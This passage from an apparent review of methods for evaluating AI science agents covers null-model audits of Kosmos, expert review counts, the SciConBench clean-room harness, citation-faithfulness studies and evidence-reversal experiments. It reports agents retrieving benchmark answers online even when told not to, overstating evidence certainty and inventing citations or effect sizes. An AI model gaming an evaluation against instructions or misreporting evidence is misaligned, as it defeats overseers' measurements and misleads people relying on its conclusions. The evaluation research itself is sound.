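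A null model, a simulation of what results would look like if the claimed effect did not exist, helps to identify such patterns. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, used null models to audit Kosmos independently of its developer. They rebuilt the analyses for hypotheses that Kosmos had generated from three public radiation biology datasets, then replaced the genes Kosmos had picked with thousands of random genes or gene sets. If random genes predict the outcome just as well, the genes Kosmos picked have no special predictive value.

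| Kosmos's claim | Sample | Result | Random genes that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA damage response genes predict how strongly cells activate p53, a protective protein | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% | Refuted |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation represses one group of genes | 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
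| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% | Supported |
| A 12-gene signature predicts the return of prostate cancer | 248 patients | Concordance of 0.613 | 1.7% | Uncertain |

Nusrat and Nusrat summarize the outcome as one supported discovery, one uncertain result and one false result. They treat OGT and CDO1 as parts of a single hypothesis with mixed results. Counting the two separately gives four claims, two of which failed.

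The p53 claim failed because it rested on only four cell lines. The correlation compares how the cell lines rank on two measures, and four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 orders. Of these, 18 give a correlation of at least 0.40 in one direction or the other, so a correlation that strong would arise by chance 75% of the time, almost exactly the rate found with the random genes. Even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would arise by chance in 2 of the 24 orders, or 8% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold. The dataset was too small to confirm the hypothesis or rule it out, so "unsupported" is a fairer verdict than "refuted", though Kosmos was still wrong to present it as a discovery.

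The prostate signature from Kosmos had a concordance of 0.613, meaning that it correctly identified which of two patients would relapse sooner about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Few random signatures in the null model did that well. The signature's hazard ratio, which measures how much the risk of relapse rises with the score, was also significant (p = 0.007), but 37% of random signatures had one at least as extreme, which an ordinary significance test would not reveal. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that the signature may largely reflect how fast cells divide, a signal that many other sets of genes also carry. An evaluator following Edison's rubric for data statements could have reproduced the significant result and marked it as supported.

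The strength of the evidence for the successful CDO1 claim depends on how Kosmos chose the gene. Only about 39 of the 10,000 random genes matched CDO1's correlation, which would be strong evidence if Kosmos had chosen CDO1 before looking at the data. Such an extreme correlation is much less surprising if Kosmos chose the gene after scanning thousands of them. Nusrat and Nusrat also tested the claim on the same 16 cell lines that Kosmos had analyzed, and they acknowledge that independent data would be a better test.

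### Errors that reviewers flag in whole reports

Experts can also review a complete report and flag the errors they notice. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data*, Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts do this for reports from four systems, including their own, CoDaS. Each system had searched data from wearable devices for biomarkers, measurements that indicate a person's health. The experts did not know which system had written each report and had to explain every flag.

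| System | Reviews | Invented content | Statistical error | Faulty logic | Contradicts biology | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDaS | 21 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Google's Data Science Agent | 21 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Google's AI co-scientist | 13 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Biomni | 21 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 4 |

Faulty logic and contradictions of known biology, the categories closest to interpretation, account for 19 of the 54 flags. Invented content and statistical errors account for 28. These counts do not contradict the Kosmos audit, because nobody counted how many statements of each type the reports contained. The categories also overlap. One reviewer criticized the Data Science Agent for running 159 statistical tests without correcting for their number. At the usual threshold, about eight of those tests would be significant by chance, so this statistical error also undermines the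 report's main claims.

A report with few flags can still be unreliable. CoDaS received only three flags, for an impossible confidence interval, some incorrect citations and a formatting fault, but its reviewers recommended major revision in 8 of 21 reviews and rejection in 3. Because the reviewers judged the reports by reading them, they would have been unlikely to spot a sample mix-up like the one Kosmos's evaluator found by reanalyzing the data.

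Kim and colleagues measured agreement between reviewers, which the Kosmos audit did not, using Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Alpha was 0.44 across the quality ratings, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want before drawing even tentative conclusions. It was 0.37 for biological plausibility, the rating most like a judgment about interpretation. The reviewers agreed much more on how the systems ranked. If Kosmos's evaluators varied as much, the gap between types of statement would be more reliable than any single verdict.

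In a separate exercise, 12 clinicians rated 17 associations from the CoDaS analyses on a five-point scale. Their ratings averaged 3.7 for whether an association was genuine, but only 2.4 for whether it added anything to existing biomarkers. Experts evidently can tell whether an effect is useful as well as real, a distinction that Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos fails to make.

Expert majorities can overlook problems too. CoDaS found that people whose sleep duration varied more had higher depression scores. Eleven of the 12 clinicians rated this association 4 or 5 for validity. The twelfth rated it 1 because the depression questionnaire includes a question about sleep, so the two measures partly overlap by design. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the overlap as a limitation, but a majority vote among the clinicians would not have reflected it.

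### How human papers compare

Published papers contain errors too, and reanalyzing them gives a rough idea of how many. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent try to reproduce 2,190 claims from 20 papers that used a US cancer registry. Numbers had to be within 5% of the published value to count as reproduced. The agent reproduced 77.4% of the claims, came close on another 3.5%, and failed on 19.2%.

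The human papers had a higher overall failure rate than Kosmos's data statements, but most of the papers' 420 failures had little to do with their accuracy. Liu and colleagues attribute 251 to data that were unavailable or that the registry had since revised, 48 to mistakes by the agent, 28 to software it could only approximate and 20 to suspected errors in extracting or grading the claims. Excluding those 347 cases, 73 of the remaining 1,843 claims (4%) failed, either because the paper did not fully specify its analysis or for reasons that Liu and colleagues could not identify. Kosmos's evaluators had the exact dataset that Kosmos used and still refuted 8 of 55 data statements (14.5%).

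Human analyses therefore look more reliable than those in the Kosmos reports, but the comparison is rough. Missing data could conceal some human errors. The papers had also been peer reviewed, and half were the most cited of the eligible papers, whereas a Kosmos report is closer to a first draft.

Kosmos's evaluators did not see its citations, so their 82.1% for literature statements measures how often they could find support somewhere in the literature. A statement could pass even if Kosmos had cited the wrong paper for it. The figure is therefore not directly comparable to the obvious human baseline, quotation accuracy, which is the share of citations in published papers where the source supports the claim.

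Interpretation is the hardest category to compare. Liu and colleagues used AI systems to look for reasonable changes to the analysis that would alter a paper's conclusions. The systems flagged 55 of the 579 findings that the agent had fully reproduced. A medical expert on the team examined ten of these and judged that nine did not establish a consequential change. The tenth needed further review.

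Some of these cases resemble Kosmos's mistakes. In a study of a rare breast cancer, human researchers found no statistically significant increase in other cancers and took this as a sign that there was no increase, although their data could not rule one out. The expert considered this a minor issue because the paper already included caveats. Kosmos's evaluators might have refuted the same sentence if they had seen it without those caveats. To find out whether 11 out of 19 is a poor result, evaluators would have to grade human scientists' interpretations under the same rubric, without knowing who or what had written them.

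## Tests against conclusions written by experts

Jung and colleagues took the questions for their benchmark, SciConBench, from Cochrane reviews, which already contain the experts' answers. They can therefore count what a report leaves out, which the Kosmos audit could not do. The benchmark started with 9,107 questions, each paired with a review's conclusion, and it grows every month as Cochrane publishes new reviews.

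One review, from October 2025, included 21 randomized trials of cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia in people with cancer. The reviewers found that the therapy may slightly improve patient-reported sleep, that benefits on objective measures are less clear, and that most of the evidence is of low or very low certainty. A language model creates each test question from a review's stated objective. The agent must then find the relevant studies and write its own conclusion of about a paragraph. Two medical students checked 100 of the questions and found that 92 faithfully reflected the review's objective.

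### From a paragraph to a score

GPT-5.1 splits both the agent's conclusion and the experts' conclusion into atomic facts. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "they" with the group of patients meant. A smaller model removes duplicates. Two doctors checked 469 of these facts and judged 96% true to the original sentence.

A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, then makes two comparisons. For recall, it checks whether the agent's conclusion contains each fact from the experts' conclusion. For precision, it labels each fact in the agent's conclusion as supported by the review, contradicted by the review, or not supported. The "not supported" label includes facts that the review does not address at all. With *S* supported and *C* contradicted facts out of *n*, the precision formula with its penalty for contradictions is:

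precision = (*S* ÷ *n*) × (1 − *C* ÷ *n*)

Suppose an agent's answer to the insomnia question contains five facts. Three match the review: patients report sleeping somewhat better, the benefits on objective measures are less clear, and most trial participants were women. The fourth, that the evidence is high-certainty, contradicts the review. The fifth, that therapy costs less than sleeping pills, is unrelated to the outcomes the reviewers examined. Precision is 3/5 × (1 − 1/5), or 0.48.

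Deleting the claim about cost would raise precision to 3/4 × (1 − 1/4), or 0.56, while deleting the claim about certainty would raise it to 3/4, or 0.75. Without the penalty, either deletion would give 0.75, so a contradiction lowers precision more than an irrelevant addition only because of the penalty.

### Blocking the target review

Cochrane publishes its abstracts free online, so an agent with web access can look up the experts' conclusion instead of working it out. Jung and colleagues saw agents do this even when told not to. They built a clean-room harness, which filters search results and web pages before they reach the agent. It blocks the target review and other pages that reveal the answer, and its paper search returns only papers published before the review. Among agents that used Google regularly, between 49.6% and 81.8% of Google searches triggered the filter.

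When Jung and colleagues tested the filter, it caught every target review but missed about 3% of all the material it should have blocked. About 7% of what it blocked was harmless. News stories that paraphrase a review without naming it could still get through.

Web filters cannot remove what a model learned in training, so Jung and colleagues used only the 268 reviews that Cochrane published after January 2025 for their main comparison. That was the latest training cutoff of any model in the comparison. The table shows F1 scores for some of the systems they tested.

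| System | No web access | Open web | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro | not tested | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |

The best clean-room score was 0.337. Clean-room conditions lowered every system's score, by 0.020 to 0.172 in the main comparison. Scores fell most for Sonar Reasoning Pro, which Jung and colleagues could restrict only through Perplexity's own search filters, but they fell almost as much for o3-deep-research (0.170).

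Most of the benefit of the open web seems to have come from finding the experts' answer. Once the filter blocked that answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 scored only 0.006 to 0.022 higher with web tools than from memory, and GPT-5.1 scored lower with the tools than without them. The filter may also have blocked legitimate evidence by mistake, which could explain part of the drops, but the scores without web access suggest that this was not the main cause. The evidence is weaker for DeepSeek and GLM, whose developers have not published training cutoff dates, so their training data may include some of the reviews.

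Jung and colleagues also tested three consumer tools with no filter, so the tools could access the experts' conclusions. Google AI Mode scored 0.361, Google AI Overview 0.384, and OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, 0.522. OpenEvidence covered only about half of the facts in the experts' conclusions, and 50.8% of its answers contradicted the review at least once.

### Where agents go wrong

Contradictions are rare among individual facts but common among conclusions, because each conclusion contains many facts. In the clean room, 6.3% of the facts from o3-deep-research contradicted the review. Its conclusions averaged about 30 facts, and 73% of its conclusions had at least one contradiction. Counting by conclusion therefore penalizes long answers. DR Tulu, a small open agent, contradicted the review in 45% of its conclusions, compared with 81% for GPT-5.1, but it wrote 16 facts per conclusion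 while GPT-5.1 wrote 53. As a share of facts, DR Tulu's contradictions were slightly more common (5.3% against 4.5%), and its F1 of 0.145 was the lowest in the study.

Jung and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen logs to find out where the errors arose. They found that agents failed at synthesis in 18 and failed to find or choose the right sources in 6. Some agents turned "very uncertain" evidence into claims that a treatment works, even after retrieving the target review. Others reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources.

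In another answer, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed that the DASH diet, which doctors recommend for high blood pressure, reduces cardiovascular risk factors and disease. Cochrane's reviewers had called the diet's effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive and rated the evidence as low to very low certainty. In MedEvidence, another test built on Cochrane reviews, the models were also overconfident and, unlike human experts, showed no skepticism toward low-quality findings.

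Twenty logs are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, but the pattern fits the prediction that errors concentrate in claims about what evidence means. A better search engine would not help an agent that overstates certainty when it already has the right review.

### Scores for newer models

The SciConBench dashboard adds results every month for the latest models from seven leading laboratories, all tested under clean-room conditions. The models answer questions from newly published reviews and a fixed core set of questions that allows comparison over time.

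In the September 2026 release, which covered 185 reviews, GPT-6.1 Sol had an F1 score of 0.411. The other six models scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall of the seven (0.481) but the lowest precision (0.264), for an F1 of 0.312.

GPT-6.1 Sol's score is well above the earlier best of 0.337, though the two come from different sets of reviews. One model, Kimi K3, scored 0.308 on 100 of the earlier reviews and 0.323 on the newer set, so the newer set does not seem much easier. But the newer set includes reviews from as far back as July 2025, and the newest models may have been trained on some of them.

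### How far to trust the scores

The labels behind these scores involve judgment, and doctors often disagree about them. Jung and colleagues had two doctors label 129 facts for precision, using the full text of the reviews. The doctors gave the same label 69% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

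The doctors' kappa was 0.519, which means their agreement was about halfway between the level expected by chance (an implied 36% or so of the facts) and perfect agreement. They agreed more often on recall, where they only had to decide whether a paragraph contained a fact (83% agreement, kappa 0.658).

A third doctor settled the disagreements. The judge model matched the final precision labels 83% of the time and agreed with each doctor about as well as the doctors agreed with each other. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of facts, but mistakes in a consistent direction remain unless evaluators correct for them. In one such case, the judge model rejected a correct statement that antibiotics do little for children with acute sinus infections, because the review used different terms for closely related conditions.

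A larger problem is that a true fact counts against precision if the review does not mention it. In the clean room, the review supported 45.0% of the facts from o3-deep-research, contradicted 6.3% and did not settle the other 48.7%. If the review is right, from 45% to almost 94% of the agent's facts could be true. The judge model also receives only the review's abstract and plain-language summary, so it can reject a fact that appears in the full text. Low precision on this test is therefore weak evidence of false statements. The omissions are easier to interpret, and o3-deep-research covered only 31.5% of the facts in the experts' conclusions.

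The experts' conclusions are also judgments, because reviewers decide how much confidence the evidence deserves, and later trials can overturn what they conclude. To see how high a score could go, Jung and colleagues submitted 100 of the reviews' own conclusions as if an agent had written them, and these scored 0.95. This shows that the scoring process takes little off a conclusion identical to the experts', but a second team of experts would probably emphasize different facts and score lower. Nobody has measured how much lower, partly because a Cochrane review can take more than two years. The gap between 0.411 and 0.95 therefore overstates how far agents fall short of human experts, by an unknown amount.

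The drop in scores from open-web to clean-room conditions is stronger evidence than the scores themselves, because both conditions use the same questions, expert conclusions and judge model.

### Whether the cited source supports the claim

Even on questions that no expert review has answered, evaluators can also check whether an agent's citations are faithful, meaning that each cited passage supports the claim attached to it. Kosmos's 82.1% figure for literature statements did not measure faithfulness.

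*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that between 3% and 13% of cited web addresses were fabricated. Real addresses can still lead to pages that do not support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. A program paired each sentence with its citation and fetched the page, and a judge model decided whether the page supported the sentence.

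For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were on topic. But the pages supported only 39% of claims for the worst of these models, GPT-5 Mini, and 77% for the best, Claude Opus 4.5. When Onweller and colleagues let models search longer by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

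Some of these failures may come from how the program paired claims with citations. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the citation may not have been intended to cover. The judge model also marked a claim as failed if it was uncertain whether the citation supported it.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for the origin of such errors in three open systems that divide the work among several agents. They compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, and classed a sentence as a hallucination if the material did not fully support it. Even when the material fully supported a sentence, the agent could have relied on an uncited passage, left out the citation, or cited too few of its sources.

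In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. In the rest, the source material supported the claim but the citations were faulty.

Summarizing documents together seems to cause more mistakes than summarizing them one at a time. In two of the systems, agents that summarized single documents made mistakes in 0.9% and 14.9% of sentences. An AI-Q agent that summarized all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0%. The systems use different language models, which may explain part of the difference.

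### Why published rates differ

The measured rate of unfaithful citations depends heavily on the verifier, the model that decides whether a passage supports a claim. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five verifiers on the same answers. The most lenient flagged about 3% of citations as unsupported in the answers with the fewest problems, while the strictest flagged roughly 14% to 18%. Much of the difference came from false alarms. On a set of human-labeled claims, the strictest verifier accepted only 25% of those the passage supported.

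The verifiers mostly agreed on which citations were sound, but rarely on which to flag. Goo and colleagues measured agreement on flags by doubling the number of citations that both verifiers flagged, then dividing by their total number of flags. The score was between 0.27 and 0.30. If two verifiers each flag 20 citations, a score of 0.30 means they both flagged only six of the same ones.

These rates are much lower than those Onweller and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Goo and colleagues gave the models a fixed set of passages, whereas Onweller and colleagues' models had to search the live web. Goo and colleagues also warn that a verifier that reads only the beginning of a passage can inflate the unsupported rate several times over. A rate of unfaithful citations is hard to interpret unless evaluators name the verifier and describe how they used it.

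### A bound on what slips through

Because no verifier is fully reliable, Goo and colleagues developed a way to limit how many unsupported citations it misses. They start with *n* citations that people have labeled as unsupported. The verifier gives each one a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for passages that seem more supportive, and they sort the scores from lowest to highest. They then choose α, the share of unsupported citations they are willing to miss, and calculate:

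*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number

The *k*th lowest score becomes the threshold, and the system flags any new citation that scores at or below it. With 25 labeled citations and an α of 0.10, *k* is 26 × 0.9 = 23.4, rounded up to 24.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which here means that a new unsupported citation is no different in kind from the labeled ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls at or below the threshold is at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α. In the example, this is 24/26, or 92%, which matches the catch rate Goo and colleagues measured with 25 labeled citations. Setting the threshold at the 90th percentile of the labeled citations' scores caught only 85%. The method works with any verifier, though a poor one will flag more sound citations to reach the same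 catch rate.

The bound applies to the share of unsupported citations that the system fails to flag, averaged over many possible sets of labeled examples. If 100 of the 1,000 citations in a long review are unsupported and α is 0.10, the system should miss no more than about 10 of them on average. The bound does not limit how many sound citations the system flags by mistake.

The guarantee also fails if real errors are harder to spot than the labeled ones. Goo and colleagues set their threshold using claims paired with the wrong passage from the same paper, which are fairly easy to recognize. They then tested it on passages that were on topic but did not support the specific claim. A threshold meant to catch 90% of unsupported citations caught only 37%, and one meant to catch 98% caught only 61%. Resetting the threshold with harder examples restores the guarantee, but people then have more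 flagged citations to review.

### Faithful citations and unsound conclusions

An agent can cite every source faithfully and still reach an unsound conclusion. A faithfulness check compares one claim with one passage, so it cannot show that the agent left out contrary studies, gave a weak trial as much weight as a strong one, or drew an inference that the sources do not justify together. Goo and colleagues also ran their verifier on 843 medical studies, each labeled with a yes or no answer to the study's question. Its verdicts had almost no relation to those answers (kappa 0.02). The researchers expected this result because the verifier was designed to test whether a passage supports a claim, not whether a conclusion is correct.

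In an answer about surgery for bleeding in the brain, o3-deep-research wrote that large trials and meta-analyses had found no statistically significant improvement in survival or recovery from early open surgery. Cochrane's reviewers considered all surgery to remove the clot, and concluded that it may reduce deaths and improve the chance of a good recovery. Both statements could be true, since open surgery is only one way to remove a clot, and the agent's sentence could pass a check against the trials it named. But a patient's family asking whether surgery might help would get a more discouraging answer from the agent than from the reviewers.

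## Experiments on whether agents follow the evidence

Researchers can test whether an agent follows the evidence by changing the evidence in a known way, running the agent again and checking whether its conclusion changes to match. Expert audits and comparisons with published reviews assess only the agent's conclusion. They cannot show whether a correct conclusion came from the data or from something the model learned in training, because the text could look the same either way. Because researchers running an experiment know what they changed, they can also tell an agent that missed a problem from one that noticed it and carried on.

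### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

Zhang and Li edited the data behind 18 multiple-choice questions in single-cell biology, the study of gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they chose in advance a statistic that determines which option the data support, then made three new versions of the data. In the harmless version, they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed some labels, which left the statistic unchanged. In the withdrawn version, they removed the evidence for the right answer, for example by deleting a gene. In the reversed version, they created counterfactual evidence by making the data support a different option, for example by swapping the values of two genes.

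Zhang and Li gave six agents a multiple-choice question about which gene marked the endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a study of human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1, and the other three options are well-known markers of other cell types. The agents chose PECAM1 in all 16 runs. After Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data, the agents still chose it in all 16 runs, although in three they reported that the data could not answer the question. Claude Opus 5.5 noted that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" and picked it as "the only option left". When Zhang and Li swapped the values of PECAM1 and another option, PAX7, the agents switched to PAX7 in only five runs.

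Across all 18 questions, the Claude agents gave the same answer after a harmless edit 98% of the time, the same rate as when they repeated a run on unchanged data. The changes in their answers after the other edits are therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The table shows percentage scores for the five models that did three runs per question. Zhang and Li marked the withdrawn version against the original answer key, as a benchmark would.

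| Model | Original data | No data | Evidence withdrawn | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 78 | 63 | 35 |

The three Claude models averaged 95% on the original data, 83% with no data and 77% after Zhang and Li removed the evidence. Three of the five models scored the same with the evidence removed as with no data, so the remaining files did not raise their scores.

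The last column combines the tests. A run counts toward evidence-grounded accuracy only if it meets three conditions:

- its answer on the original data is correct
- its answer changes when the evidence is withdrawn, or it reports that the data cannot decide
- its answer moves to the newly supported option when the evidence is reversed

The Claude models averaged 41% on this measure. In the PECAM1 example, all 16 runs were correct but only three met all three conditions, so accuracy is 100% and evidence-grounded accuracy is 19%.

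Removing the evidence shows a weakness in the benchmark more than in the agents, because an agent that must pick one of four options should pick the most likely one, even from memory. Reversing the evidence tests the agents more fairly, since the data then support a definite answer. The Claude agents followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

With only 18 questions, the differences between models are uncertain. The 95% interval for how often Opus 5.5 followed reversed evidence runs from 39% to 80%. Haiku 4.5, the least accurate model, has the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, partly because it often changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn without saying that any was missing. Under a stricter rule that requires agents to say so, every agent scores between 17% and 28%.

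### Prior knowledge against the data

An agent might keep the original answer because it cannot analyze the new data or because it relies on prior knowledge. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in both the text and the data of the ten questions that name genes. The evidence stayed the same, but the models could no longer recognize the genes.

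When codes replaced the gene names, the Claude models' accuracy on these questions without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing. Their accuracy with data barely changed (94% to 91%), so the agents could still do the analysis. They followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. Prior knowledge therefore explains much of the failure to follow the evidence, though the codes also removed other clues that gene names carry.

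Results were similar on four synthetic genetics problems, where the models had little relevant knowledge to fall back on. Zhang and Li reversed these datasets so that the true answer changed in a known way, for example from positive to negative. The Claude agents' answers changed to match in 53% of cases, about as often as two runs on identical data agreed with each other (47%). The agents responded to the evidence here but analyzed it badly. Opus 5.5 passed 42% of its runs on the original data, Sonnet 5 passed 17% and Haiku 4.5 passed none.

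In open-ended research, the main weakness of a model with no prior for the result is therefore likely to be the quality of its analysis. But when a new result contradicts what the field believes, the model may favor the accepted view, and scientists often care most about these results.

A judge model that reads the whole trajectory may not notice when an agent fails to follow the data. Zhang and Li gave Opus 5.5 the original answer key and condensed trajectories from the reversed data. In only about 12% of comparisons, it scored a run that followed the data above one that didn't, where 50% would mean no preference. When they told it that matching the key was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support its answer, the figure rose to 83%. The trajectories contained the information the judge needed, but the first prompt led it to grade agreement with the key.

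### Planted defects and misleading tools

Real research also goes wrong when data are faulty or software produces a plausible but invalid result. In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) planted such problems in life-science tasks built from public datasets. They tested eight models on 203 tasks at three levels.

At the data level, an agent checks whether a dataset is fit to use. Some datasets contain a planted defect, such as contamination from stray RNA, and others are sound. At the analysis level, the data or the tools may be misleading. In one task, the agent uses a program to find stretches of the genome that carry a certain chemical mark. The program's default setting looks for narrow peaks, but this mark covers broad regions. With that setting, the program runs without an error and the result looks complete, but it understates how much of the genome is marked.

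At the hypothesis level, the agent receives a file of evidence and may propose an explanation and an experiment to test it. In 14 of the 22 files, the evidence contradicts textbook expectations. Three other models then criticize the proposal over three rounds, and the agent can defend or revise it.

| Level | Tasks | What full marks require | Perfect scores | Mean score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
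| Data checks | 79 | Diagnosing a defect and handling it properly, or accepting sound data | 60.8% | 74.1 |
| Analysis | 102 | A correct result, recognition of the problem, a suitable method and a conclusion that reflects the limits | 34.2% | 68.4 |
| Hypotheses | 22 | A claim the evidence supports, sound reasoning and a novel, testable idea | 0.6% | 64.8 |

Perfect scores fall sharply, while mean scores drop by less than ten points. Much of the difference comes from the rubrics, which count a response to an analysis task as perfect only if it earns full marks on all four components. If agents earned full marks on each component 76.5% of the time, independently, only 34% of their responses would be perfect.

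A perfect score is even harder to get on the hypothesis rubric, because it rewards novelty as well as correctness. The eight models gave 172 eligible responses, so a rate of 0.6% means one perfect response. In 78 of the 172, the agent proposed no hypothesis, which earns partial credit at best. In another 44, the hypothesis earned no credit for novelty. About 71% of the responses therefore could not have been perfect, however well the agent reasoned about the evidence. In 8 of the 22 files, the evidence agrees with the textbooks and the expected response is to confirm an ordinary result, which leaves little room for novelty.

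The three levels also use separate tasks, so an agent's mistake in a data check does not carry into its analysis, and the falling rates do not measure how errors compound over a run. Some evidence still suggests that hypotheses are the hardest part, since they were the lowest-scoring level in 47% of model-subject combinations, compared with 34% for analysis and 19% for data checks. But in a smaller set of physics tasks, agents averaged higher on hypotheses (65.0) than on analysis (55.7).

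Scores also varied widely by subject, which a single score per model would hide. GLM-5.3 scored 100 on data checks for protein stability and 3.5 on analyzing CRISPR screens, experiments that disable genes to see which ones cells need.

Agents also raised many false alarms. The eight models each checked eight sound datasets and correctly accepted only 19 of the 64 (30%). GPT-6 Astra earned the most credit for handling defective datasets but accepted only one of its eight sound ones, while Claude Opus 5 accepted five. An agent that suspects everything will find most planted defects, so a high detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. A scientist who relied on such an agent could discard good data.

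To test how strongly prior knowledge influences models, Huang and colleagues asked each model what it expected before showing it any surprising evidence. They counted a task only if the evidence contradicted that expectation, because otherwise a model with no prior knowledge of the subject would look open-minded. Kimi K3 moved toward the evidence in 92% of eligible cases, Claude Opus 5 in 62% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 21%. GPT-6 Astra did so in none, because it declined to give a hypothesis every time.

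When Astra declined to give a hypothesis, it usually gave a reason based on the evidence, which is different from rejecting the evidence. In the physics tasks on radioactive decay, it accepted results that contradicted its expectation but stayed cautious about their cause. Models differ too much in this respect for an average to describe any one of them.

### Coding the steps of an agent's reasoning

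Researchers can also record what agents do with the evidence they collect, without altering it. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some were workflow domains, where tasks such as building a model of a catalyst surface have a well-defined route to the answer. Others were hypothesis-driven domains, where the agent must propose and test explanations, for example to identify the metal ions in an unknown solution.

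Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models, got full marks for building surfaces. On the ion tasks, its average score with the better-performing harness fell from 0.60 with a few possible ions to 0.28 with 15 or more. But the workflow scores were near the maximum only when the instructions were detailed. With an atomic force microscope, which maps surfaces at the nanometer scale, Sonnet 4.5 got full marks when the task specified all the settings and zero on the two versions with the least guidance. Scores seem to depend on how much the instructions leave open as well as on the kind of reasoning a task needs.

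To study the reasoning itself, Ríos-García and colleagues turned each trajectory into a diagram. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and so on, then linked them, for example connecting a piece of evidence to the judgment it informed or the hypothesis it contradicted. It supplied a quotation for each label and link. Software then searched the diagrams for predefined patterns. Evidence counted as ignored if no link led from it to any later judgment or hypothesis.

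In one run, an agent trying to identify a molecule requested a list of compounds with the right chemical formula. The tool returned 20 candidates, including the correct one. The agent remarked on the list but never used it to narrow the options, and kept guessing structures one at a time.

| Pattern | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored some evidence | 68% |
| The agent never tested one of its hypotheses | 53% |
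| The agent revised a belief after evidence contradicted it | 26% |
| The agent checked one hypothesis with several independent tests | 7% |

The 68% is the share of trajectories with at least one unused result, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Many unused results may be harmless, since an agent doesn't need to interpret every file listing it requests. The rate was in fact highest in workflow domains (82%), where agents did best, and lowest in hypothesis-driven ones (60%). It was also higher for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (81%) than for the much weaker GPT-OSS-120B (35%).

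The 26% also needs careful interpretation, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to revise it. Contradictions that the agent leaves unresolved are a more direct sign of error. They appeared in 23% of trajectories for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B.

The coding method may also inflate some of these rates. Ríos-García and colleagues told the labeling model to leave out any link it was unsure of, and each missing link can make evidence look ignored. The model read each trajectory in overlapping windows of 20 messages, so it could have missed evidence that an agent used much later. Three experts reviewed the coding of 25 trajectories and agreed with 95.7% of the labels and links, which supports the links the model drew but is weaker evidence about the ones it left out. The appendix also gives conflicting rates for individual models. For Claude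 Sonnet 4.5, the rate of revision after contradiction is 41% in a table but 4% in the text. The table fits the overall figure of 26% much better.

### Separating the model from the harness

A poor conclusion could come from the language model or the harness around it. Ríos-García and colleagues ran each of three models in two harnesses on the same tasks. In one harness, ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its next action as text. In the other, it requests tools in a structured format.

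They then measured each model's abilities separately with questions on the knowledge and reasoning that each domain requires. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. The chance of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

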